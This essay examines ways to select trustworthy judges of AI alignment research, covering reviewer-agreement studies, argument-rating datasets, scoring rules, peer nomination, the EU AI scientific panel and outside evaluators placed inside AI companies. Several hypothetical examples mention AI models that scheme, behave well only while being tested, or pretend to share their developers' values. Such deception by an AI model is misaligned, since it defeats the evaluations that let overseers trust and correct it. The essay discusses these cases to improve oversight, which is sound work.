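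The AI models in TASTE appear to have had a shared habit of this kind. They were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but many did so anyway. On the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question, 16 of the 19 models picked the proposal favoured by the human labels less than half the time when they could see the question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average. The sample is small, and the human labels may be wrong. Still, a selector who took the models' agreement as independent confirmation because they came from several companies would have been misled.

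The formula also assumes that every question has a right answer. If one researcher cares more about whether a project is feasible and another about whether it is new, they can disagree without either making a mistake.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions, and an AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. The share for each cause is approximate, since the model both chose the categories and assigned the disagreements to them.

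| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |

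In about a quarter of the cases, one researcher had missed something in the text or the literature. These cases do have a right answer, and both researchers know it once one points to a sentence and the other concedes having overlooked it. A selector who has candidates discuss proposals in pairs can count how often each one misreads, catches a partner's misreading, and admits their own.

Factual disagreements that an experiment could settle are a good source of sealed predictions. If two candidates disagree about a proposal because only one expects a technique to work on larger models, the selector can ask both for a probability and then have someone test it.

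Researchers can disagree indefinitely about how much weight to give different criteria. In one discussion, a researcher defended a study of whether jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to ignore its safety training) leave detectable traces, because it was the simplest first step. The other thought the idea was unoriginal and cited related work. They agreed to differ and hardly changed their rankings. Counting such a disagreement against either of them doesn't help a selector. The panel's organizer can decide in advance how much novelty should matter and ask candidates to judge by that standard.

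### Two committees reviewing the same papers

Low agreement is common outside alignment too. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 the conference received more than five times as many submissions, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%.

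The two committees agreed on 77% of papers. Because both rejected most of what they read, they would have agreed on about 65% even if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. To compare studies like these, a selector can calculate where the judges' agreement falls between chance and perfect agreement.

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This is about 35% for NeurIPS in 2021. In TASTE, it is 36% for strongly confident researchers after discussion and 6% for first opinions at all levels of confidence. It is 54% for the filtered pairs.

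In 2021, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less on the very best papers. One committee chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. An oversight panel that funds a few proposals out of hundreds would be making that kind of choice. Beygelzimer and colleagues also found that reviewers' discussions and authors' replies barely changed how much the committees agreed. The correlation between their average scores went from 0.575 to 0.586.

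Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of disputed papers about the decisions. In 48% of responses, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. But in some cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. Like the misreadings in TASTE, these problems have right answers, so a selector could find capable reviewers by looking for people who caught them.

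The two committees' warnings overlapped even less than their verdicts did. One flagged 23 of the 882 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. That is more overlap than chance would produce, but it still suggests that one small group will miss many of the concerns another would raise. The same could easily be true of unusual safety problems.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked for the cause of the 2014 disagreements. They split each reviewer's score into a part shared by all reviewers of the paper, a part for the reviewer's general generosity, and a remainder particular to that reviewer and paper. After they removed differences in generosity, the shared part and the remainder were almost exactly equal in size.

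They call the shared part objective, but the calculation shows only that reviewers had it in common. If every reviewer overrated papers with elaborate mathematics, the shared part would include that mistake. Cortes and Lawrence make the same point with two imaginary committees that agree perfectly because both choose papers by counting references. They add that where errors are unavoidable, some variation between committees is useful because it prevents the same kind of good paper from being rejected every time.

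Cortes and Lawrence also compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' later citations. Among 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to collect more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Some of that contrast may come from the narrow range of scores among accepted papers, and citations are a crude measure of quality. Still, agreement is probably more informative when judges reject something than when they praise it.

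### Agreement about arguments

Judges can agree much more closely when they have something narrower to judge. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people can judge whether a particular objection damages a particular text, even in philosophy, decision theory and risks from AI, where nobody can check the conclusions. Their dataset, LMCA, had grown by August 2026 to 560 short texts and 1,461 critiques of them. Emery Cooper rated almost all of the critiques, and other researchers independently rated some of them.

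Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality is how much the text would suffer if the claims the critique attacks were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is the share of a believer's confidence that the critique should remove. The other scales are correctness, clarity, irrelevant content, whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and an overall score that starts from the product and adjusts for the rest.

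The rubric gives an example in which a text argues that perfect memory makes AI systems potentially very dangerous. A critique replies that perfect memory doesn't necessarily make a system dangerous, and describes a harmless system that remembers a great deal. The critique scores high for strength, because its example works, and very low for centrality, because the text never said that every such system is dangerous. Two people who disagree about the danger can agree on both scores.

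Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement between raters as a weighted average of the gaps between their scores, with half the weight on the overall score. A value of 0 means identical ratings. Three other people each rated some of the same critiques as Cooper, and their average gaps from Cooper's first ratings were 0.139, 0.151 and 0.159. On the same critiques, GPT-5, the best AI model at the time, had gaps of 0.204 to 0.211.

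They also tested how well first ratings predict the ratings people reach after discussion. Four people separately rated 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, where they were told to change a score only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. Their first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final ratings differed from it by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed from it by 0.169.

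Most of the improvement may not have needed discussion. Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the final average. She then rechecked most of them alone before any discussion, and the gap fell to 0.077. She could also see AI models' ratings at that stage but thought they helped little. A selector should therefore have candidates reread their own verdicts before they talk to anyone, which takes less time than a discussion and keeps their opinions independent.

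The final average isn't ground truth. It includes each rater's own scores, and a group that talks for eight hours may converge on the opinion of its most persuasive member. Four of the six raters also wrote the paper, and they use a rubric they made themselves. They acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

Three large disagreements remained after the discussions. One was over a critique that compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. The critique used this thought experiment to argue that people in the same condition are equally free, however they got there. One rater gave it 0.35 overall and another gave it 0.78, largely because they differed on how convincing they found the intuition. Arguments about whether an AI system's behaviour counts as deception often depend on intuitions too.

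Because human ratings are noisy, even a perfect judge couldn't match them exactly. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, LMCA scores a model by the correlation between its overall ratings and the average human ones, multiplied by 100, and perfect ratings would score about 85. If human ratings correlate at 0.85 with perfect ones, two independent sets of human ratings would correlate at about 0.85², or 0.72, well above the NeurIPS committees' figure of less than 0.6.

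Agreement is much higher here than in TASTE, likely for several reasons. A critique and its target are both on the page, while the value of a proposal depends on how an experiment will turn out and how much anyone will care. The items in LMCA also vary more in quality, which makes agreement easier, because they include many weak critiques by AI models and some strong ones by the raters themselves. In TASTE, one system wrote all the proposals and filtered them for quality, and 72% of the researchers' scores were 2 or 3. The LMCA raters also discussed each critique in their test for about nine minutes, compared with four minutes for a proposal in TASTE.

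The two studies also measure agreement differently, which accounts for part of the gap between their results. If one person scores two items 0.45 and 0.43 and another scores them 0.43 and 0.45, they agree almost perfectly by the LMCA measure and disagree completely by the one used in TASTE.

The most useful finding for a selector may be that raters largely agreed, after discussion, about how strong one critique was, even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. One case is weak evidence that people can judge arguments fairly, but a selector can test each candidate for this ability without knowing any right answers. Each candidate states their view on a disputed question, such as whether current training methods will keep working on much more capable models, and then rates objections to both sides. If a candidate rates objections to their own view 0.2 lower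 than other people do, and objections to the opposing view 0.2 higher, their opinion is probably distorting their judgment. The other raters need to include people from both sides, because if everyone shared the candidate's view, the candidate's bias would look normal.

### Comparing three judges with one another

Agreement between two judges can't show which of them is better, but agreement among three can. Let s be a judge's skill, 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If mistakes are independent and all questions equally hard, then for judges 1 and 2

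2 × agreement − 1 = s₁ × s₂

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 58%, and judges 2 and 3 on 56%. The products of each pair's skills are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. This gives s₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so s₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 60% for judge 3. A selector with forty candidates can do this for every group of three and average each candidate's results.

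The method fails when judges share errors. Suppose judge 1 is right 90% of the time, while judges 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time and make exactly the same mistakes. Judges 2 and 3 agree on everything, and each agrees with judge 1 on 58% of questions. The calculation then gives judges 2 and 3 an accuracy of 100% and judge 1 an accuracy of 58%. Two colleagues with the same theory could produce a milder version of this result without copying each other.

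### Coherence and consistency in one person

Other methods score a judge without treating agreement as accuracy. To compare how they perform when most judges share an error, suppose the forty candidates read an argument that a new model isn't scheming. The argument depends on a general theory of how AI systems behave. Thirty-six candidates accept the theory and put the chance that the argument is wrong at 10%. The other four reject the theory and put the chance at 70%. The theory is false and the argument is wrong, but nobody will find out in time to score the forecasts. If the selector could score them, each of the thirty-six would have a Brier score of 0.81 and each of the four would have 0.09.

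The first method checks whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. The dataset ACCoRD, also by Cooper and colleagues, does this for AI models. For example, one copy of a model gives the probability of A, and another copy gives the probability that A and B are both true. The second number shouldn't be higher, because A is true whenever both are. The dataset contains nearly 14,000 rules like this, of 18 types, and people have checked 567 of them.

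A candidate might give a 30% chance that the next model will behave well only when it is being tested, and in a later session a 40% chance that it will do so and that its developers won't notice. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, so the selector knows there is a mistake without knowing anything about the model. Changing both numbers to 35% would give the candidate a better total Brier score whatever happens. If the model doesn't behave this way, the score falls from 0.25 to 0.245. If it does, the score falls from 0.65 to 0.545 if the developers notice and from 0.85 to 0.845 if they don't. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that every incoherent set of probabilities can be improved in this way.

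Unlike separate copies of a model, people remember their earlier answers, so the selector should ask related questions weeks apart and mix them with others. Small inconsistencies may come only from rounding or mood, so they matter less than large or frequent ones.

Testing for coherence doesn't help with the false theory. A candidate who holds the majority view can coherently give the argument a 10% chance of being wrong and a 4% chance of being wrong in a way nobody notices, and a dissenter can just as coherently give it a 70% chance of being wrong. The test only identifies people who reason carelessly about probabilities.

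The second method uses repeated ratings. In the early 2000s, the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau built on an idea of the statistician William Cochran and proposed measuring expertise as a ratio, now called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio.

ratio = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination here is how much a judge's ratings vary between different things, and inconsistency is how much they vary when the judge rates the same thing on separate occasions. Weiss and Shanteau propose that an expert consistently sees differences that others miss. Neither measure is enough alone, because a judge could be perfectly consistent by giving every report a 5, or seem to discriminate by rating at random.

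Suppose Iris and Jonas each rate three reports out of ten, then again two months later. Measuring both quantities as variances gives these results.

| | Report A | Report B | Report C | Variance between reports' averages | Variance between readings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1, then 3 | 4, then 6 | 7, then 9 | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Jonas | 4, then 6 | 5, then 7 | 6, then 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

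Iris's and Jonas's scores drift by the same amount, but Iris separates the reports much more clearly. A judge who rated at random would get a ratio of about 0.5 with this calculation, so nothing suggests that Jonas can tell the reports apart.

TASTE offers some evidence that consistency goes with accuracy. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some AI models changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 points. The models that changed least tended to match the human labels best, though the correlation between size of change and accuracy (−0.46 across 19 models) is only just distinguishable from chance. A selector could run the same check on people by showing them a pair again some weeks later, in reverse order.

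However, a judge can have an excellent ratio while applying the wrong standard. The 36 candidates who accept the false theory might rate every argument by how well it fits the theory. They would give very different scores to different arguments and repeat those scores on a second reading. A dissenter still working out what was wrong with the theory might change their mind between readings and get a lower ratio.

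### Closeness to other people's forecasts

A selector can also score candidates by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's. The average or median forecast of a large group is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, because individual errors partly cancel out. When no outcome is available, the selector can use the crowd's forecast in its place and calculate each candidate's squared distance from it. This gives a score immediately, even for a question about 2050.

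The mistakes cancel only if people make different ones. In the example of the false theory, the median forecast is 10%. The majority have a distance of zero, while the dissenters, who were the only ones nearly right, have a distance of (0.7 − 0.1)² = 0.36. The method would also have favored the less accurate forecaster in the wager about the mathematical olympiad. Christiano's forecast was closer to the superforecasters' 2%, but Yudkowsky's was closer to what happened.

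If candidates know that the selector will use this method, they also have a reason to state the popular opinion instead of their own.

Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for questions whose answers will come too late or never. They put forecasters in separate groups and rewarded each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Since the groups can't communicate, the best strategy is supposed to be working out what a careful group would conclude from the evidence, which is close to working out the truth. In their experiment on questions that did have answers, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes.

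This works only while the truth is the easiest answer for both groups to converge on. If both groups consist mostly of believers in the false theory, both medians will be 10%. A dissenter who reports 70% will score badly, so one who understands the field well will report 10% instead. The selector then learns that the dissenter can predict colleagues, but never sees the one opinion that would have been useful.

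A selector can avoid this by asking for each candidate's own forecast and a prediction of what others will say, then using the prediction to measure how well candidates understand people they disagree with. For example, candidates who think current safety methods are nearly sufficient would predict the median answer of those who think the methods are hopeless, and vice versa. Someone whose prediction is far off probably doesn't understand the other side's reasons. These predictions have correct answers, which the selector can calculate once everyone has replied.

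### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, published a method called the Bayesian truth serum, which can reward minority opinions. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted.

information score = ln(share who gave the answer / predicted share)

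The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who thinks an argument is flawed will usually expect that view to be more common than someone who thinks the argument is sound would. A person's sincere answer is therefore the one they should expect to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that if there are many respondents who start from the same assumptions, and everyone else answers honestly, a person does best by answering honestly too.

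Each person also receives a prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

prediction score = Σ (actual share) × ln(own prediction / actual share)

If 10% of candidates call the argument flawed, someone who predicted 8% scores about −0.003, and someone who predicted 30% scores about −0.12. Each candidate's total is the sum of their two scores.

The method can pick out people who know something that others don't. In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used a version of it to choose answers instead of scoring people. Most people said yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg also knew that many others would get it wrong, so they too predicted a large yes vote. "No", the correct answer, was therefore more popular than people had predicted on average. A researcher who notices that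 a model could tell it was being tested may similarly realise that most readers will miss this.

Whether the four dissenters about the false theory would benefit depends on what the forty candidates believe about each other.

| | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dissent is more common than expected** | | | |
| "The argument is flawed" | 10% | 5% | 0.69 |
| "The argument is sound" | 90% | 95% | −0.05 |
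| **Dissent is less common than expected** | | | |
| "The argument is flawed" | 10% | 20% | −0.69 |
| "The argument is sound" | 90% | 80% | 0.12 |

The same four people, with the same correct opinion, score far above the others in one case and far below them in the other. The second case seems more likely in alignment. The field is small and its best-known dissenters write a great deal, so most researchers have read them and may overestimate how many people share their views. A shared error would then score as surprisingly common, and the candidates who had avoided it would rank last.

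## Peer nomination, reputation and official appointment

A selector can also ask candidates to judge one another instead of judging research. In peer nomination, people in a field name the colleagues they consider best at some task, and the selector ranks candidates by their nominations. The method takes little effort and needs no questions with known answers. Colleagues may also know things an outside selector can't see, such as who finds flaws in drafts and who admits mistakes. Goldman's novice could treat their opinions as appraisals by other experts, as long as those experts can recognise good judgment.

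### Counting and weighting nominations

The simplest scheme gives everyone the same number of nominations and counts how many each candidate receives. The answers depend heavily on the question. People asked who does the best alignment research will name those who produce impressive work, while asking whose objections have most often changed their mind about a paper makes them think about evaluation. The selector should collect the answers privately and not let anyone name themselves.

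A simple count of nominations gives poor judges as much weight as good ones. Weighted schemes try to fix this by using the nominations to set how much each person's nominations count. Everyone starts with the same weight and divides it equally among the people they name. Each person's new weight is the total they receive.

new weight of a candidate = Σ (nominator's weight / number of people the nominator names)

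The selector repeats the calculation until the weights settle. Google's PageRank used the same idea to rank web pages, with links in place of nominations.

Suppose four researchers take part. Kira and Leo name only each other. Nils names only Mara. Mara names Nils and also Kira, because she admires Kira's work.

| | Kira | Leo | Mara | Nils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations received | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
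| Starting weight | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After 2 rounds | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| After 4 rounds | 44% | 44% | 6% | 6% |
| After 10 rounds | 49% | 49% | 1% | 1% |

Leo ends with the same weight as Kira, although only Kira named him. Mara loses almost all of her weight because she was the only one to name somebody outside her own pair. Half of her weight passes to Kira in each round, and none of it comes back. If Kira had split her support equally between Leo and Mara, the weights would have settled at a third each for Kira and Mara and a sixth each for Leo and Nils.

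The usual fix takes back 15% of the weight in each round and shares it equally among everyone. Kira and Leo would still hold 81% of the weight. Giving the 15% to someone the selector has already verified instead works only slightly better. If Mara were that person, the pair would still hold about two-thirds, because Mara named Kira.

The weights would be the same whether Kira and Leo were excellent judges or merely friends who admire each other. To guard against counting friendship as good judgment, a selector can ignore nominations between people who share an employer, a supervisor or a recent paper. If each pair in the example works together, only Mara's nomination of Kira remains, and it is the only one that would be useful evidence to a sceptic. In a small field, however, this rule may exclude most of the nominations.

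### Standing among peers and accuracy

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, compared experts' standing among their peers with their accuracy. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in subjects such as biosecurity, public health and ecology. The participants ranged from novices to people with 50 years of experience. They introduced themselves, then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer test questions on the workshop's subject. A person's status was the average rating from the others.

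Everyone then answered five to ten questions about quantities and probabilities. The organisers knew the answers, partly from unpublished experimental results. Participants gave a best guess and a range, saw one another's estimates, usually discussed them, and answered again in private.

The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Across the workshops, people's ratings of themselves correlated with the ratings they received from others at between 0.68 and 0.94. Status also correlated with years of experience, at between 0.49 and 0.84. In two workshops, people based their ratings on introductions of about a minute, and self-ratings and peer ratings still correlated at 0.68 and 0.85. The organisers could therefore probably have found much of the information in these ratings on people's CVs.

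The next table gives the correlation between experts' status and their accuracy. A positive number means that better-regarded experts were more accurate. Burgman and colleagues scored errors, so the signs in their paper are the opposite.

| Workshop | People | Questions | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
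| 4 | 25 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 14 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations is statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that status can't identify the accurate people and that the only way to find them is to test everyone.

That claim goes a little further than their data. With 20 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so workshops of this size could detect only a strong relationship. Most of the correlations are positive. Combined across the six workshops, with more weight for the larger ones, the correlation is about 0.19 for the first answers and 0.18 for the second, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.37. The tests were also short, so luck in the scores probably made the relationship look weaker than it is.

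A correlation of 0.19 would still be little help in choosing a panel. If forty alignment researchers resembled these experts, the five with the highest standing would be about 0.3 standard deviations more accurate than average. Based on figures from the Good Judgment Project, five forecasters picked for their accuracy in the previous season would be about 0.7 standard deviations more accurate than average.

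In the third workshop, status was a slightly misleading guide to accuracy before the discussion and a fairly informative one afterwards, because several of the most experienced participants improved a great deal after hearing the others. The workshop had only 13 people, so this may be chance, but a panel that deliberates would benefit from members who make good use of what others know. In all six workshops, accuracy improved on average from the first answers to the second. The group's average second answer was usually at least as good as the first answer of its most respected member.

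Only one of the 124 participants in Burgman and colleagues' study refused to let the researchers use their estimates, which should reassure selectors who fear that eminent people won't agree to a test. But those participants answered factual questions about their own subjects, and alignment researchers may be less willing to let a selector score them on questions that will decide who has influence over AI companies.

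### Colleagues who have watched the work

The evidence for peer opinion is much stronger in research on military personnel and employees. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Edwin Hollander asked US Navy officer candidates which of their classmates would make good officers, and the nominations predicted how superiors rated those classmates years later. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research on hiring and, after statistical corrections, put the correlation between colleagues' ratings and job performance at 0.49, almost the same as the 0.51 for tests of general intelligence.

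How well the peers knew each other probably explains part of the contrast. Officer candidates live and train together for weeks and see how their classmates behave when they are tired or wrong. Many of Burgman's participants had not observed each other in comparable conditions.

The two kinds of research also measure success differently. Most studies of employees use supervisors' ratings, while Burgman and colleagues compared opinions with facts. If confidence and charm impress colleagues and supervisors alike, part of the 0.49 is one opinion predicting another. Leadership is a special case too, because officers find it easier to lead when their peers respect them. Being popular doesn't similarly help someone judge research questions, such as whether a model had noticed it was being tested.

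In experiments, some small teams have identified their most accurate member little better than chance, while others have done clearly better. Teams seem to do best when they learn the right answers as they work. Without that feedback, members easily mistake the most talkative people for the most knowledgeable. In a 1995 experiment, Diane Wei Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote trained people to assemble radios. Groups whose members had trained together later made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained separately, apparently because they had learned who was good at what. Researchers who argue a safety case badly don't get the kind of feedback that people get from assembling a radio badly.

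A selector should prefer nominations from people who have worked closely with a candidate on experiments that produced clear results. A collaborator may have heard the candidate call an exciting result a bug, and then seen the team find the bug or fail to find one. That collaborator's opinion is worth more than those of many people who have only read the candidate's papers. The selector can ask each nominator to describe two or three occasions when the candidate's judgment was tested in this way, including one where the candidate was wrong, and then check the accounts with someone else who was there. A nominator who describes no such occasions is probably repeating the candidate's reputation.

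### Reputation in a small field

Independent nominators are hard to find in alignment because the field has few employers, training programmes and funders. The person who nominates a candidate may have hired them, taught them or competed with them for the same grant. When the European Union appointed 60 experts on AI in 2026, five were current or former members of one research centre at the University of Cambridge. That is roughly what to expect when a selector draws 60 people from a small field, and it isn't a sign of favouritism.

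Alignment researchers have argued on their own forums about what a reputation in the field is worth. One side argues that engineers can call a design good because the machine works, but nobody has yet aligned a system far more capable than people. Calling alignment research good therefore means predicting that it will help, and a good researcher is someone whose work many people expect to help. Leading figures' opinions count for more, and they became leading figures because others admired their work. On this account, the field rates research much as PageRank rates web pages.

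Critics of relying on reputation reply that researchers can examine each other's reasons. If several people multiply 67 by 23 in their heads and get different answers, they can compare their working and will soon settle on 1,541, regardless of who is most famous. On this view, researchers who go by each other's standing have stopped thinking about the problem itself. Defenders of relying on reputation answer that hardly anything in alignment can be worked through as completely as a multiplication.

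In blind ratings, raters who discussed individual objections gave them similar scores even where they disagreed about the conclusion, but researchers who compared whole proposals agreed barely more often than chance. A nomination for "finding holes in arguments" therefore probably rests on something the nominator could check, while one for "knowing which research agendas are promising" is more likely to rest on what other people think.

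Several researchers worry that status and ideas about what counts as good research reinforce each other. If research counts as good when prominent people approve of it, and people become prominent by doing research that counts as good, an early mistake can last a long time. Suppose ten people have influence in a field and six of them prefer one approach to another. Each year ten more people gain influence, all of whom prefer the majority's approach. After three years, 36 of the 40 influential people prefer it. A selector who asked those 40 for nominations would see 90% agreement, which grew from a six-to-four majority without any new experiments.

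Real fields are less closed than that. The loop should be weakest in experimental work, where an unknown researcher with a striking result that others can reproduce doesn't need anyone's approval. It should be strongest in conceptual work, where a newcomer has to persuade people who already have a view. One suggestion from within the field is to hold competitions in which assessors compare two anonymous proposals point by point, so that people gain status on merit, though the assessors would still judge merit by their own standards.

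Nominations also mean less when the nominator and nominee belong to different schools of thought. In a discussion about holding a yearly review of alignment research, one researcher warned that the field's two broad camps each do plausibly useful work but neither understands why the other's is useful. Outsiders would therefore learn little about the value of one camp's research from the other's ratings, and newcomers who trusted those ratings would pick up wrong beliefs. Another participant suggested giving each major organisation a fixed number of votes. That would stop one camp from outvoting the rest, but it wouldn't help its members understand research they don't see the point of. A panel should give a low opinion from the opposite camp much less weight than a high one.

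### How well researchers know each other's views

People often nominate the candidates they think their colleagues respect, so it matters whether they know what their colleagues think. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Respondents said how far they agreed with various statements, then estimated how far the alignment community agreed with each one. Of those surveyed, 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more.

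The respondents were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising. Evals (tests of model behaviour) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) came first, and theoretical work came last.

Respondents were much worse at predicting their colleagues' opinions on other matters. Most didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) within five years, but thought most of their colleagues did. They expected the community to see alignment research and work on more capable AI as incompatible, but most respondents disagreed. They also overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues value high intelligence, and underestimated how much they value hard work and working well with others.

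Berg and colleagues recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, so some of the respondents' apparent errors in predicting what "the community" believes may come from the sample. If respondents were thinking of senior staff at the main laboratories, their predictions may have been right for that group and wrong only for people who fill in forum surveys. AE Studio favours neglected approaches to alignment, so it had a stake in one of its headline findings, that researchers don't think current work covers enough ground.

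Even with those doubts, this pattern should worry anyone who selects researchers by nomination. Researchers seem to know what is popular, which they can see from papers, jobs and grants, but know less about what their colleagues privately believe. Nominations for "the most respected judge" would then be an accurate guide to what is popular. A Bayesian truth serum run on these respondents would have given lower scores to those who expected artificial general intelligence within five years, because their view was rarer than people predicted.

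How researchers rank research directions could also distort nominations. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evals and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. If so, nominators will tend to know and admire people who work in those areas, and a panel chosen by nomination may have few members who can judge theoretical arguments.

### The EU's scientific panel and California's register

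Governments have begun to appoint people to judge AI systems under published rules. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel that advises the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The panel can also formally alert the office to serious risks.

The European Commission accepted applications for its AI Scientific Panel from June to September 2025. Candidates needed expertise in general-purpose AI, the effects of AI, or related fields such as model evaluation and risk assessment (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 people for two-year terms. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026) describes their experience as covering frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of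 AI on society.

Many of the rules concern balance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel must have at least one expert from each EU member state and each associated European country, and no more than three from any country. At least 80% of the experts must come from those countries, and the Commission must aim for a fair balance of men and women. So for at least 27 of the 60 places, the Commission was effectively choosing among applicants from a single member state. The limit of three makes it harder for a circle of colleagues from one country to dominate, but it would also exclude the fourth-best judge in a country with several excellent ones.

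According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, each member has to publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures for preventing conflicts of interest. Outsiders can therefore see what an expert has worked on and whom they might be tempted to favour. But none of these requirements makes candidates show that their past judgments were right, so someone who routinely approves flawed safety arguments could meet them all.

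California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment doesn't measure competence. But alignment lacks a list, kept by someone other than the auditors, of who audited what and which audits drew complaints, and a register could build one over some years.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. The two companies have since chosen different people, on different terms.

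According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), evaluators should be expert in assessing the most capable models and understand how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' values. They also shouldn't own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists the remaining requirements as access to information about training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Of these requirements, only expertise bears directly on whether an evaluator's verdicts will be correct, and Anthropic describes it as knowledge, which someone with poor judgment could also have.

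Anthropic gave the fullest access to six employees of METR, who have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, generally, the models' design. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can complain publicly if it thinks a redaction goes too far.

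Other evaluators start with less access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

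This comes closer to a test of judgment than anything else in these schemes, since an evaluator earns greater trust by doing work that others can read. But the company under review decides whether the evaluator has passed. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison isn't perfect. One large difference is that regulators, rather than the bank, choose the examiners.

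A company can bias the results through its choice of evaluators even if all of them are honest. Suppose six evaluators would each score the same safety argument out of 100, and their leniency varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company picks the most lenient one, the score will typically be about 13 points too high. A rule against evaluators owning shares in the company would not prevent this, because none of the six has a conflict of interest. Anthropic's choice of METR is some evidence that it didn't select for leniency, since METR had publicly found in May that part of an Anthropic risk report did not support its conclusion.

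Evaluators have also had to bargain over their independence. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, from unnamed sources, that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once. That would protect trade secrets, but because the field is so small, it would also leave each company with fewer good judges to choose from.

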